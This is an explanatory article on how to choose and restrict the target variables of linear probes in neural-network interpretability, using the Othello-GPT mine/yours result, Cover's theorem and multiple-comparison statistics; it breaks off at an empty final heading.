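# Choosing what a linear probe should predict: searching over target variables without fooling yourself

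## What a probe's target is and why it has to be chosen

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen quantity, called its target variable or target, from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, use probes to find out what information a network holds while it processes an input, such as whether a statement is true, where a city lies, or which squares of a game board have a piece on them. Most quantities can be defined in more than one way, and each definition is called a parameterization. A distance can be expressed in kilometres or as the logarithm of kilometres. A disc on a board can be labelled as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A probe may fail on one parameterization and succeed on another, so whoever trains it has to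 choose, and may be tempted to try several.

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, for each position in the input (such as a word in a sentence or a move in a game). This list is the activation, x. For a numerical target y, the probe is a linear regression, ŷ = w·x + b, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For a categorical target, the probe computes one such weighted sum per category and picks the category with the largest sum. Training changes only the probe's weights and constants, not the network.

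For categories the usual score is accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. For numbers it is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean of the target. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that always answers with the mean has 0, and one that does worse than the mean has a negative value.

A probe has hundreds of weights, so it can fit its training examples partly by memorising accidental patterns in them. Probes are therefore scored on held-out data, which weren't used to fit the weights. This guards against overfitted weights, but not against overfitting the choice of target. If someone trains probes for ten parameterizations of the target and reports the one with the best held-out score, the held-out data have helped to choose the target, which makes them a selection set. A test set, in the strict sense, is data that nobody looks at until the choice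 of target is final.

### What "linearly encoded" claims

A more powerful probe would often score higher, but its score would be harder to interpret, because a large enough network could recover the raw input from the activations and work out the answer itself. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give this as the reason linear probes are so common, and they add a mathematical one. If two language models produce identical output scores on every input, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations can differ only by an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). A linear probe with new weights can make exactly the same predictions after any such change.

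The target can also be rescaled and shifted without changing how well the probe fits. Replacing y with 2y + 5 leaves R² unchanged because the weights and the constant adjust to compensate. It therefore doesn't matter whether a probe predicts temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Choosing between a distance in kilometres and its logarithm does matter, because the logarithm is nonlinear and no adjustment of the weights can compensate for that.

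When a linear probe does well, people say that the network "linearly encodes" or "linearly represents" the quantity. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the phrase is well defined only relative to a particular network, layer, feature and dataset. Their proposed definition also asks for a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The network linearly represents the feature if there are weights W and a constant b for which

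E[ loss(W·x + b, y) ] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over the stated distribution of inputs. With accuracy as the yardstick, the loss is simply the error rate. The definition sets apart a further claim, that the network's later layers actually use the representation to produce the output. A probe cannot establish that, however high its score; it takes an intervention on the activations.

A researcher can choose everything in the inequality, including y. Papers that report probe results tend to discuss W at length but y only briefly.

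### A worked example

Take the smallest possible case: an activation consisting of one number, a, which the network sets to z³ for some quantity z in the input. Let z be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. There is no noise and there are unlimited data. A probe for the target z³ has an R² of 1. For the target z, both variables have mean zero, so the best achievable R² is their squared correlation, and since the average of an even power zⁿ over this interval is 1/(n + 1),

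R² = (E[z·z³])² / (E[z²]·E[z⁶]) = (1/5)² / ((1/3)·(1/7)) = 21/25 = 0.84.

The missing 0.16 comes from fitting a straight line (here 1.4a) to a curve. No information is missing, since z is exactly the cube root of a.

R² is lower still for other targets. If the target is only the sign of z, the same calculation gives 7/16, or about 0.44. If it is z², which discards the sign of z, R² is 0, although the activation still determines z² completely. The same activation therefore scores 1, 0.84, 0.44 or 0, and whether the network "linearly encodes z" depends on which target the investigator has in mind and on the tolerance. It also depends on the data, because if z takes only the values −1 and 1, then z and z³ are the same variable and both probes are perfect.

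Real activations show milder versions of this. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, built a probe that learns both its weights and its target, a smooth function f(z) that a linear function of the activation predicts well. The method requires f to have mean zero and variance one, because otherwise it could always achieve a perfect prediction by choosing f = 0. Modell applied it to Meta's Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books with their release dates, and of 17,381 places in the United States with their coordinates. For the dates, the best function the method found was almost exactly the year itself, so the obvious target was close to the best one. For the places, the best learned function of the coordinates had a higher R² on held-out places than either latitude or longitude, the two targets that earlier work had used.

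### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case in which changing a probe's target changed the result comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and black moves first. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times after it is placed, so the list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

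Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It was trained only to predict the next move from the sequence of squares played, and its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. To test whether it kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47.05% of the time. The linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer, only five to seven percentage points better than the same probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board at all, the representation did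 not have a simple linear form.

A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. Each disc was now "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so black discs were "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs were "mine" at even-numbered ones. They trained the probes on up to 3.5 million games, used 512 others to decide when to stop, and tested on 1,000 more. Linear probes for black, white and empty were 62.2% accurate in the first layer and about 75% accurate in every later layer. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty rose from 90.9% in the first layer to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that nonlinear probes reached on the old labels.

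Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. The table gives per cent accuracy at each layer, with Li and colleagues' figures converted from error rates.

| Layer | Li and colleagues: linear, black/white | Li and colleagues: nonlinear, black/white | Hazineh and colleagues: linear, black/white | Hazineh and colleagues: linear, mine/yours |
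|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

With the old target, the linear score falls slightly through the network, and a reader who saw only those scores might conclude that the later layers lose track of the board. With the new target, the score rises through nearly all the layers. Changing the target therefore reverses the conclusion about depth as well as the one about linearity.

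Mine/yours is a different variable from black/white because it combines the colour of the disc with whose turn it is. Merely swapping the names black and white would have achieved nothing, since a linear probe for the swapped labels is the old probe with two of its outputs exchanged. Write colour as c = +1 for black and −1 for white, and turn as t = +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then a disc is mine when c·t = +1 and yours when c·t = −1. Suppose the network represents the product c·t along one direction of its activations. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse, so both average roughly zero. A linear probe therefore can't use that direction to tell black discs from white ones. A nonlinear probe can do better, provided the turn is available somewhere in the activation, because it can multiply c·t by t to recover c.

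This account also roughly predicts the 75%. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether somebody has played there, which Li and colleagues noted is a linear function of the moves. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the remaining 47%, or about 76% in total. The probe may therefore have detected empty squares very well and disc colour barely better than chance.

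The search consisted of a single change from one definition to another, among functions of the joint state of disc and turn. An occupied square has four combinations of colour and turn, which allow fourteen two-valued targets that are not constant, or seven if label swaps are discounted: colour, turn, mine/yours, and four that single out one combination, such as "black disc with black to move". The rules of the game give a reason to prefer mine/yours. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for a legal move refer only to which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's, so a network that has to predict legal moves for both sides needs that distinction and can ignore black and white. Both 2023 papers also found attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the sequence) that attend only to every other move, as one would expect if the network sorts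 moves by player. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predicted moves by adding the probe's directions to its activations.

These numbers are three and four years old, and the network is tiny by today's standards, with 25.3 million parameters, but researchers still use it as a test bed. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied whether its activations reveal rule violations. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again obtained 99% with linear probes and the relative labels.

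The field has not settled on one convention, however. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains linear board probes on models of chess games and labels pieces by absolute colour, as Li and colleagues did, while acknowledging that others label them by side to move. Papers also differ in how they score probes. The Othello probes in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) are regressions, scored by correlation, on a smaller network. Their scores are lower than the 2023 figures, which the paper attributes to these differences. Comparing "how linear" two networks are across such papers therefore also means comparing the papers' choices of labels, probe type and score.

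### Two ways to be misled

Li and colleagues' negative result on Othello was correct for the target they had chosen but misleading about the network. This doesn't justify redefining the target until a linear probe works, because such a search can just as easily produce a misleading positive result.

One way a search can mislead is by picking a target that the network doesn't compute. This can happen by chance, because every score on a finite sample has some error, and the highest of twenty scores is more likely than a typical one to have benefited from it. It can also happen because some targets are easy to guess from superficial features of the input, which the activations carry anyway. A search over only such targets would still return a winner. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that the old Othello target, black/white/empty, can be predicted with 80% accuracy from who placed each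 disc, ignoring all flips. The linear probe reaches only 74%. For mine/yours, the corresponding baseline is 81%, far below the probe's 99%.

The other danger is that the claim may be uninformative even when the score is genuine. Any single number in an activation is a function of the input, because the network computed it from the input. If that function is chosen as the target, a linear probe can predict it with an R² of 1. This works for any layer of any network, including one with random weights. "The network encodes the board linearly under some definition" is therefore true of nearly any network if every definition is allowed. Lee and colleagues make a related complaint about the hypothesis that networks represent *some* features linearly, which is that its defenders can always dismiss a counterexample by redefining, after the fact, what counts as a feature. Someone who searches over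 parameterizations of a single feature may do the same without noticing.

The two problems need different remedies. Testing on fresh data exposes a target that won by luck, because its high score won't repeat. It doesn't expose an empty claim, because a target copied from the activation will score 1 on every new sample. The mine/yours result is informative because one short rule covers all 64 squares and every move of the game, and that rule follows from what a legal move is. A labelling invented separately for each square, with exceptions wherever the probe had trouble, might also have reached 99%, but it would have told us almost nothing about the network.

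## Deciding which targets are allowed to count

We can make precise the objection that nearly any network encodes the board linearly under some definition. Suppose the network's activation x depends only on the state of the world z, such as the position on a board, so that x = φ(z). Suppose also that φ is injective, meaning that different states always give different activations. Then φ(z) is a complete description of the state, because you can in principle work out z from it. If φ(z) is the target, a probe that copies the activation (W is the identity matrix and b = 0) has an R² of 1.

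Unlike a target copied from a single number in the activation, φ(z) keeps all the information about the state. Injectivity alone therefore guarantees that there is a definition of z that the network encodes linearly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, raise the same problem for the term "world model", since one could apply any function to the activations and define the network's model of the world as the output.

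For language models, injectivity is a reasonable assumption. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) justifies it on the grounds that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so the chance that two sentences share exactly the same vector is negligible. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of these networks are not injective on arbitrary vectors, but still counts language models as invertible on a restricted set of inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title.

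However, these arguments concern the input, not the state. Many sequences of Othello moves lead to the same position, and the network's activations differ between them, so a copied activation describes the game so far and not just the board. For states, the objection applies to the average activation in each state. A linear probe works to the extent that individual activations lie close to the average for their state.

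### Four states and seven targets

In Othello, the disc on an occupied square is black or white, and it is either black's or white's turn, which gives four joint states. The average activation in each state is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A two-way labeling marks each of the four points +1 or −1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 labelings. A labeling is linearly separable if some linear function plus a constant is positive at the points marked +1 and negative at the others.

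If the four points don't lie in a common plane, all 16 labelings are separable, because a linear function in three dimensions has three weights and a constant, which are enough to produce any four values at those points. For the same reason, a linear function can fit any numerical target perfectly on the averages. In a plane, the function has only two weights and a constant, and 14 of the labelings are separable. Excluding the two constant labelings and counting labelings that differ only by a label swap as one reduces the 16 to the seven targets listed earlier.

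| Arrangement of the four averages | Separable labelings, of 16 | Targets that succeed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a common plane | 16 | 7 |
| In a plane, no three on a line | 14 | 6 |
| Four separate points on a line | 8 | 3 |
| Two points, with two states at each | 4 | 1 |

When the averages lie in a plane, their arrangement determines which target fails. Suppose they form a square, with black/white along one side and the turn along the other. The discs that are "mine" then sit at two opposite corners and the discs that are "yours" sit at the other two, so no straight line separates them. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). If mine/yours runs along one side instead, with the turn still along the other, the black discs occupy opposite corners and black/white fails.

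The Othello results fit an arrangement in which the four averages form a square with mine/yours along one side, or one in which only mine/yours matters. They don't fit four well-separated averages in three dimensions, because black/white would then have succeeded too. The failure of black/white is part of the evidence, because if both targets had scored 99%, the success of mine/yours would have shown little more than that the network distinguishes the four states.

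A probe's success on a target is informative only if probes for comparable targets fail. Comparable targets have the same number of categories, in similar proportions, and take about as long to define. "Black disc with black to move" is not comparable with mine/yours, because it picks out one corner of a square, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. A probe for it would succeed in both of the squares just described, so its success can't distinguish them.

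The uninformative case occurs in real neural recordings. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, analysed the activity of about 200 neurons in each of two monkeys. A visual cue told the monkey either to repeat its previous choice or to switch. The task had eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. In one monkey, linear classifiers could decode almost all of these splits while the cue was on the screen, although only four of them corresponded to variables that the researchers had named. The fact that the rule (repeat or switch) was decodable in this monkey is therefore little evidence of how it did the task. A stricter test, which trained the classifier on some conditions and tested it on others, did find structure. Of the cue's shape and the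 rule, only the shape passed this test during the cue in the first monkey, and only the rule passed in the second.

### Cover's formula

The counts for four points are special cases of a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 and that Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, review and extend. In a form suited to probes with a constant, the number of separable labelings of N points in d dimensions is

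C(N, d) = 2 · Σ binom(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d,

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The points must be in general position: no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to d dimensions. Otherwise the formula is an upper bound, which is how *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states it. For four points it gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 in a plane and 2(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16 in three dimensions.

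Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The proof adds one new point to N old ones. Every separable labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift of the boundary then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) labelings extend in two ways. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and repeating the step down to a single point gives the formula.

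By the formula, a linear probe on Othello-GPT's 512-dimensional activations can realise every labeling of up to 513 points in general position. It can realise more than 99.99% of labelings for 900 points, exactly half for 1,026, and fewer than one in a million for 1,200. But the relevant dimension may be much smaller than 512. Häberle and Bölcskei show that if data lie on lower-dimensional pieces, the number of points at which half of all labelings remain separable is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any piece. If the activations in an experiment span only 50 dimensions, a probe can realise half of all labelings at about 100 points.

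A linear probe will therefore almost certainly fail on an arbitrary labeling of ten thousand board positions, so the objection is weak there. It is strongest for variables with a handful of joint states, which are also the easiest to think up alternative definitions for.

### Grue, structure and rocks

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a version of this problem in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two make different predictions about emeralds examined later. We can't exclude grue just because its definition mentions a time, since that depends on which terms we start with. If "bleen" is defined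 like grue but with the two colours exchanged, a speaker who starts with grue and bleen has to mention the time to define green. Othello has the same symmetry, because multiplying colour by turn gives mine/yours, and multiplying mine/yours by turn gives colour.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. In the logician's sense, a relation is just a set of pairs, and any set of pairs counts. Any collection with enough members therefore has any given structure under some relation. So if Russell was right, science reveals only how many things there are, as Russell conceded. Similarly, the claim that "the activations have the structure of a chessboard under some relation" means only that there are enough different activations.

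Hilary Putnam applied this kind of reasoning to computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a rock passes through physical states p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄. We can treat it as implementing a machine that goes through the states A, B, A, B by defining A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄". David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also have moved on as the program requires had it been in a different state. Chalmers also wanted the computation's states to have several components, each with its own counterpart in the physical system.

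Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, doubt that such conditions are enough. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if an invertible translation of the system's variables, followed by some grouping, makes interventions on the system match interventions on the algorithm. If every translation is allowed, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept this result but distinguish claims of implementation that are merely true from those that explain something. An explanation should help predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child has learned a general algorithm for comparing relations, the skill should carry over to pairs of arrows. A translation that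 has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect the skill to carry over.

On many accounts, a system represents a fact only if it can also misrepresent it. If an investigator adjusts the definition of a target until it agrees with the network on every input, the network can never misrepresent that target. When a network gets a few board squares wrong, a simple definition that counts those as errors can explain more than a complicated one that fits the network's every output.

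### Total information and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues turned a similar objection against probing in general. The mutual information I(T; S) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on S can increase it. Let S be a sentence, φ(S) the network's activations for it, and T some linguistic property, such as the part of speech of a word. If φ is injective it has an inverse, so

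I(T; S) ≥ I(T; φ(S)) ≥ I(T; φ⁻¹(φ(S))) = I(T; S).

All the terms are equal, so the activations contain as much information about the property as the sentence does. The same holds for any other injective network, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that if probing is meant to measure information, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, and that a perfect probe would teach them about language and not about the network. Researchers seemed to want a measure of how easy the information is to extract, which the field still needed to define.

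Their experiments show how far real probes fall short of perfect ones. They estimated how much information the activations of multilingual BERT, a language model, carry about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In theory BERT's activations contain at least as much information as a context-free vector, yet the estimates for BERT were higher in only five languages. In Turkish they were lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. This can happen because the theorem applies to an unlimited probe, and a real probe has to learn from a finite sample.

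Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition of the kind Pimentel and colleagues asked for. Fix a family V of permitted predictors. The uncertainty about Y that remains given X is the lowest average loss that any member of V achieves,

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ],

where f[x](y) is the probability (or density) that f assigns to y after receiving x. The usable information is the improvement over having no input:

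I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a number, with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the target. The R² of a linear probe therefore already measures usable information. Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same mutual information about the enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted text.

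In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Replacing every sentence with a unique serial number preserves all the mutual information but makes the result useless, so mutual information can't be what a probe is meant to measure. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and say that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction, pointing out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

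This answers the objection to probing, but it doesn't settle which targets to allow, because I_V(X → Y) depends on Y as well as on V. Freedom to choose the target can partly substitute for a more powerful probe. If a linear probe predicts f(y) for some invertible function f, then applying f⁻¹ to its output gives a nonlinear probe for y. In the earlier example where the activation is z³, a linear probe for z³ followed by a cube root recovers z perfectly. Anyone who rules out nonlinear probes because they are too powerful therefore needs to restrict the target too, since searching freely over f restores that power.

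### What each restriction costs

The simplest restriction is to limit the family of targets in advance. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that both the probe and the function from the world to the target come from classes of simple functions that the investigator specifies beforehand. They admit that when the world has no exact mathematical description, "simple" may have to mean "describable in terms a person can understand", which is vague. The family may also omit the right answer, as one limited to absolute colours would for Othello-GPT. A family specified in advance can still be too large, since a list of a million definitions gives the investigator a million chances to succeed.

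Penalizing targets for the length of their definitions allows a large family of candidates while discouraging elaborate ones. Suppose seven definitions are available for a square. Specifying one of them for the whole board takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Choosing separately for each of the 64 squares takes about 180 bits, so the resulting target would need to fit much better to justify its length. Description-length probing already counts the bits needed to transmit the probe and the labels, according to Hewitt and colleagues' summary. The penalty would add the bits needed to define the target.

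Penalising targets by the length of their definitions raises two difficulties. The first is that a constant scores best, because its definition is very short and predicting it takes no information. The investigator therefore has to stipulate what the target must convey, for instance that target and turn together determine the board. The second difficulty, due to Goodman, is that length depends on the vocabulary. If "mine" and "yours" are basic words, "black" and "white" have longer definitions. The penalty still reliably counts against a definition with a separate clause for every square, because changing a few basic words won't shorten it much, but it can't be used to choose between colour and colour times turn.

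We can choose between candidate targets by working out what the task requires, as Hazineh and colleagues do when they argue from the rules for a legal move. This argument can be made before training a probe. However, it shows what a perfect player needs, and a network may rely on shortcuts or carry variables that its next output doesn't require. Taken to its limit, the argument also leads to the wrong target, the list of legal moves itself, since nothing is more necessary for predicting legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude such cases by requiring that no function as simple as the probe can compute the target from either the input or the output.

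The most demanding restriction is that the network must use the variable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that when activations are high-dimensional, some linear map will probably pick out a simple aspect of the world that the rest of the network ignores. Ruling this out requires interventions, which take more work than probes and may also fail to single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute XOR and used interventions to test two candidate algorithms against it. Both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

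These restrictions belong at different stages of a search over targets. Limiting the family and penalizing length require no data, so both can be done before any training. The task's requirements are best used to predict which candidate will win. Interventions take enough work that it makes sense to run them only on the winner.

### Writing down the family for a board game

The following procedure produces a candidate family before any probing, with Othello as the example.

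1. State the claim in one sentence, together with the result that would count against it. Here the claim is that the network records each disc relative to the player to move. A linear probe for absolute colour that did equally well would count against it.

2. List the basic variables and say where each comes from. For an occupied square, let p be +1 if black placed the disc and −1 if white did. Let f be +1 if the disc has since changed colour an even number of times and −1 if an odd number. Let t be the turn, coded as before. The rules of the game supply all three. Empty squares form a third category under every definition.

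3. Fix a rule for combining the variables, and apply it in full. The rule here is to multiply any of p, f and t together, which gives seven targets. Three two-valued variables have eight joint states and so allow 127 different two-way targets, of which 35 split the states evenly. The family consists of seven of those 35, and all seven have equally simple definitions.

4. Apply each definition to all squares and all moves. A choice made square by square is a different and far larger family.

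5. Write down which targets should succeed under the claim and under its main rival, as in the table.

| Target | Meaning | If the network records discs by player to move | If it records discs by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | whose turn it is | succeeds | succeeds |
| p | which colour placed the disc | fails | succeeds |
| p·t | whether the player to move placed it | succeeds | fails |
| p·f | black or white | fails | succeeds |
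| p·f·t | mine or yours | succeeds | fails |
| f | even or odd number of colour changes | fails | fails |
| f·t | no natural meaning | fails | fails |

6. Fix everything else that could tip the result: the layers, the type of probe, the score, the tolerance for calling a target linearly encoded, and the margin by which a winner must lead.

7. Report all seven scores. If f and f·t succeed along with the rest, the eight average activations are probably in general position, and the high score for mine/yours doesn't support the claim.

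8. Date the list and keep it open. If the scores suggest a new definition, add it with the date and the reason. It then belongs to the family, and the data that suggested it can no longer serve as its test.

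## Estimating how far a search inflates the best score

After writing down the candidates, you can count them and use the count for a first estimate of how well the best one would score if the network encoded none of them.

Call a target useless if the activations carry no information about it. With two equally common labels, a probe for a useless target is right half the time on average, but on any finite test set it will do a little better or worse. The p-value of a result is the probability that a useless target would score at least that well. By convention a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 5%, so one useless target in twenty passes. Such a pass is called a false positive. If someone runs m independent tests on useless targets, the chance that none of them passes is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise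 error rate, is therefore

1 − 0.95ᵐ.

A researcher who tries two useless definitions has just under a 10% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. With twenty, the chance is 64%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

### Forking paths

The obvious culprit is someone who runs many tests and hides the failures. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem also arises for an honest researcher who runs only one. Write y for the data, T for the test and φ for the choices that go into an analysis, such as how to code a variable or which cases to exclude. They distinguish four procedures:

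- T(y): only one test is possible.
- T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is often called fishing.

Researchers accused of fishing tend to reply, truthfully, that they did only one analysis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but think that most let the data influence their analysis choices, T(y; φ(y)), while believing those choices were independent of the data, T(y; φ). The difference matters because a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, including which analysis the researcher would have chosen.

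Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect found only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher can also divide the seven-point scale of party allegiance into parties in several places. All of these choices are reasonable, but the researcher could make any of them after looking at the data.

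In the simplest case, a researcher has two useless, independent targets, plots the data, and tests only the more promising one at the 5% level. That test passes whenever either target would have passed, so the false positive rate is just under 10%, the same as if the researcher had run both tests.

Suppose someone's probe for black and white discs fails. They notice that the errors depend on whose turn it is, redefine the target as mine/yours and train one more probe. If the errors had clustered at the edge of the board, the new definition might have treated edge squares separately, and if they had clustered late in the game, it might have involved the move number. If the first probe had worked, there would have been no new definition. The candidate family includes all these definitions, although nobody trained a probe for most of them. In the blog post *Forking paths come from choices in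 data processing and also from choices in analysis*, Gelman (2018) rejects the idea that redefining a variable is more innocent than choosing a test, since both produce forks. Gelman prefers to present all the relevant comparisons together, ideally combined in one statistical model, which is a stronger version of reporting all seven scores for the Othello board.

Nobody can count the analyses that a researcher would have run. The best available substitute is to assume a generously large number and check whether the result still holds. This can work because the best score rises very slowly with the number of candidates.

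### The best of many useless targets

The family-wise error rate is the chance that a search produces at least one false positive, but it doesn't measure how high the best score will be. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper on rankings of language models, gives a short proof that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If each of m independent scores has probability F(x) of being at most x, the probability that all of them are is F(x)ᵐ, which is smaller. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed any given level.

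For accuracy we can put a number on this. On n independent test items with balanced labels, the score of a useless target has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), which is 1.58 percentage points for 1,000 items. The expected best score is then about

50% + e_m · √(0.25/n),

where e_m is the expected largest value among m draws from a standard normal distribution. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation due to the statistician Gunnar Blom:

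e_m ≈ Φ⁻¹( (m − α) / (m − 2α + 1) ).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the normal distribution, and α is a constant between 0.39 and 0.5. With α = 0.39, the formula gives 1.88 for twenty candidates, where the exact value is 1.87, and 3.2 for 960 candidates.

A search can easily reach hundreds of tests. Trying 20 definitions of the target variable at eight layers and three input positions, with two types of probe, takes 20 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 960 tests.

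| Independent tests of useless targets | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected best accuracy, 1,000 items | Expected best accuracy, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 92% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| 960 | over 99.9% | 55.1% | 50.5% |

With 960 tests, a false positive is practically certain, but the expected best score is only five points above chance on 1,000 test items and half a point above chance on 100,000. Going from 20 tests to 960 raises the expected best score by about two points on the smaller test set. Even a million useless targets would raise it to only about 58% on that set.

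By this estimate, luck doesn't explain the Othello result. Nanda and colleagues tried mine/yours after black/white had failed, so their analysis was forked in Gelman and Loken's sense. But they tested on 1,000 games. Even if each game counted as a single item and the search had covered a million useless targets, the expected gain from luck would be under eight points, and the actual gain was about 25. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity isn't a huge problem when real differences and samples are large and measurements are precise.

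The table assumes independent scores, which a real search rarely has. The 48 versions of one definition (eight layers, three positions, two probe types) share the same labels, so their scores tend to be positively correlated. With normally distributed errors, this correlation lowers the expected maximum. If all 48 versions of each definition always scored the same, the search would amount to twenty tests. The expected best score for the whole search therefore lies between 53%, the value for twenty tests, and 55%, the value if all the scores were independent.

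*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measured this inflation using one language model with eight combinations of settings, such as whether the prompt included worked examples. The experiment repeatedly picked the best combination on small random samples from MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best combination by 3.1 points on average. When each answered its own eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points. Sharing questions helps partly because each combination answers more of them and partly because an easy sample raises all the scores together. Candidate targets should therefore be scored on the same items.

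In the shared design, the winning combination was on average only 0.4 points worse than the true best, so the search chose well, though it was much less accurate at estimating the winner's score. McLatchie and Vehtari also distinguish between choosing well and estimating accurately, and add that the inflation is negligible when one candidate is far better than the others. They warn that it can compound when a search keeps the best candidate at each step and builds on it. This is how someone searches when they repeatedly add exceptions to a target's definition, each time keeping the one that helps most.

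### Targets with adjustable coefficients

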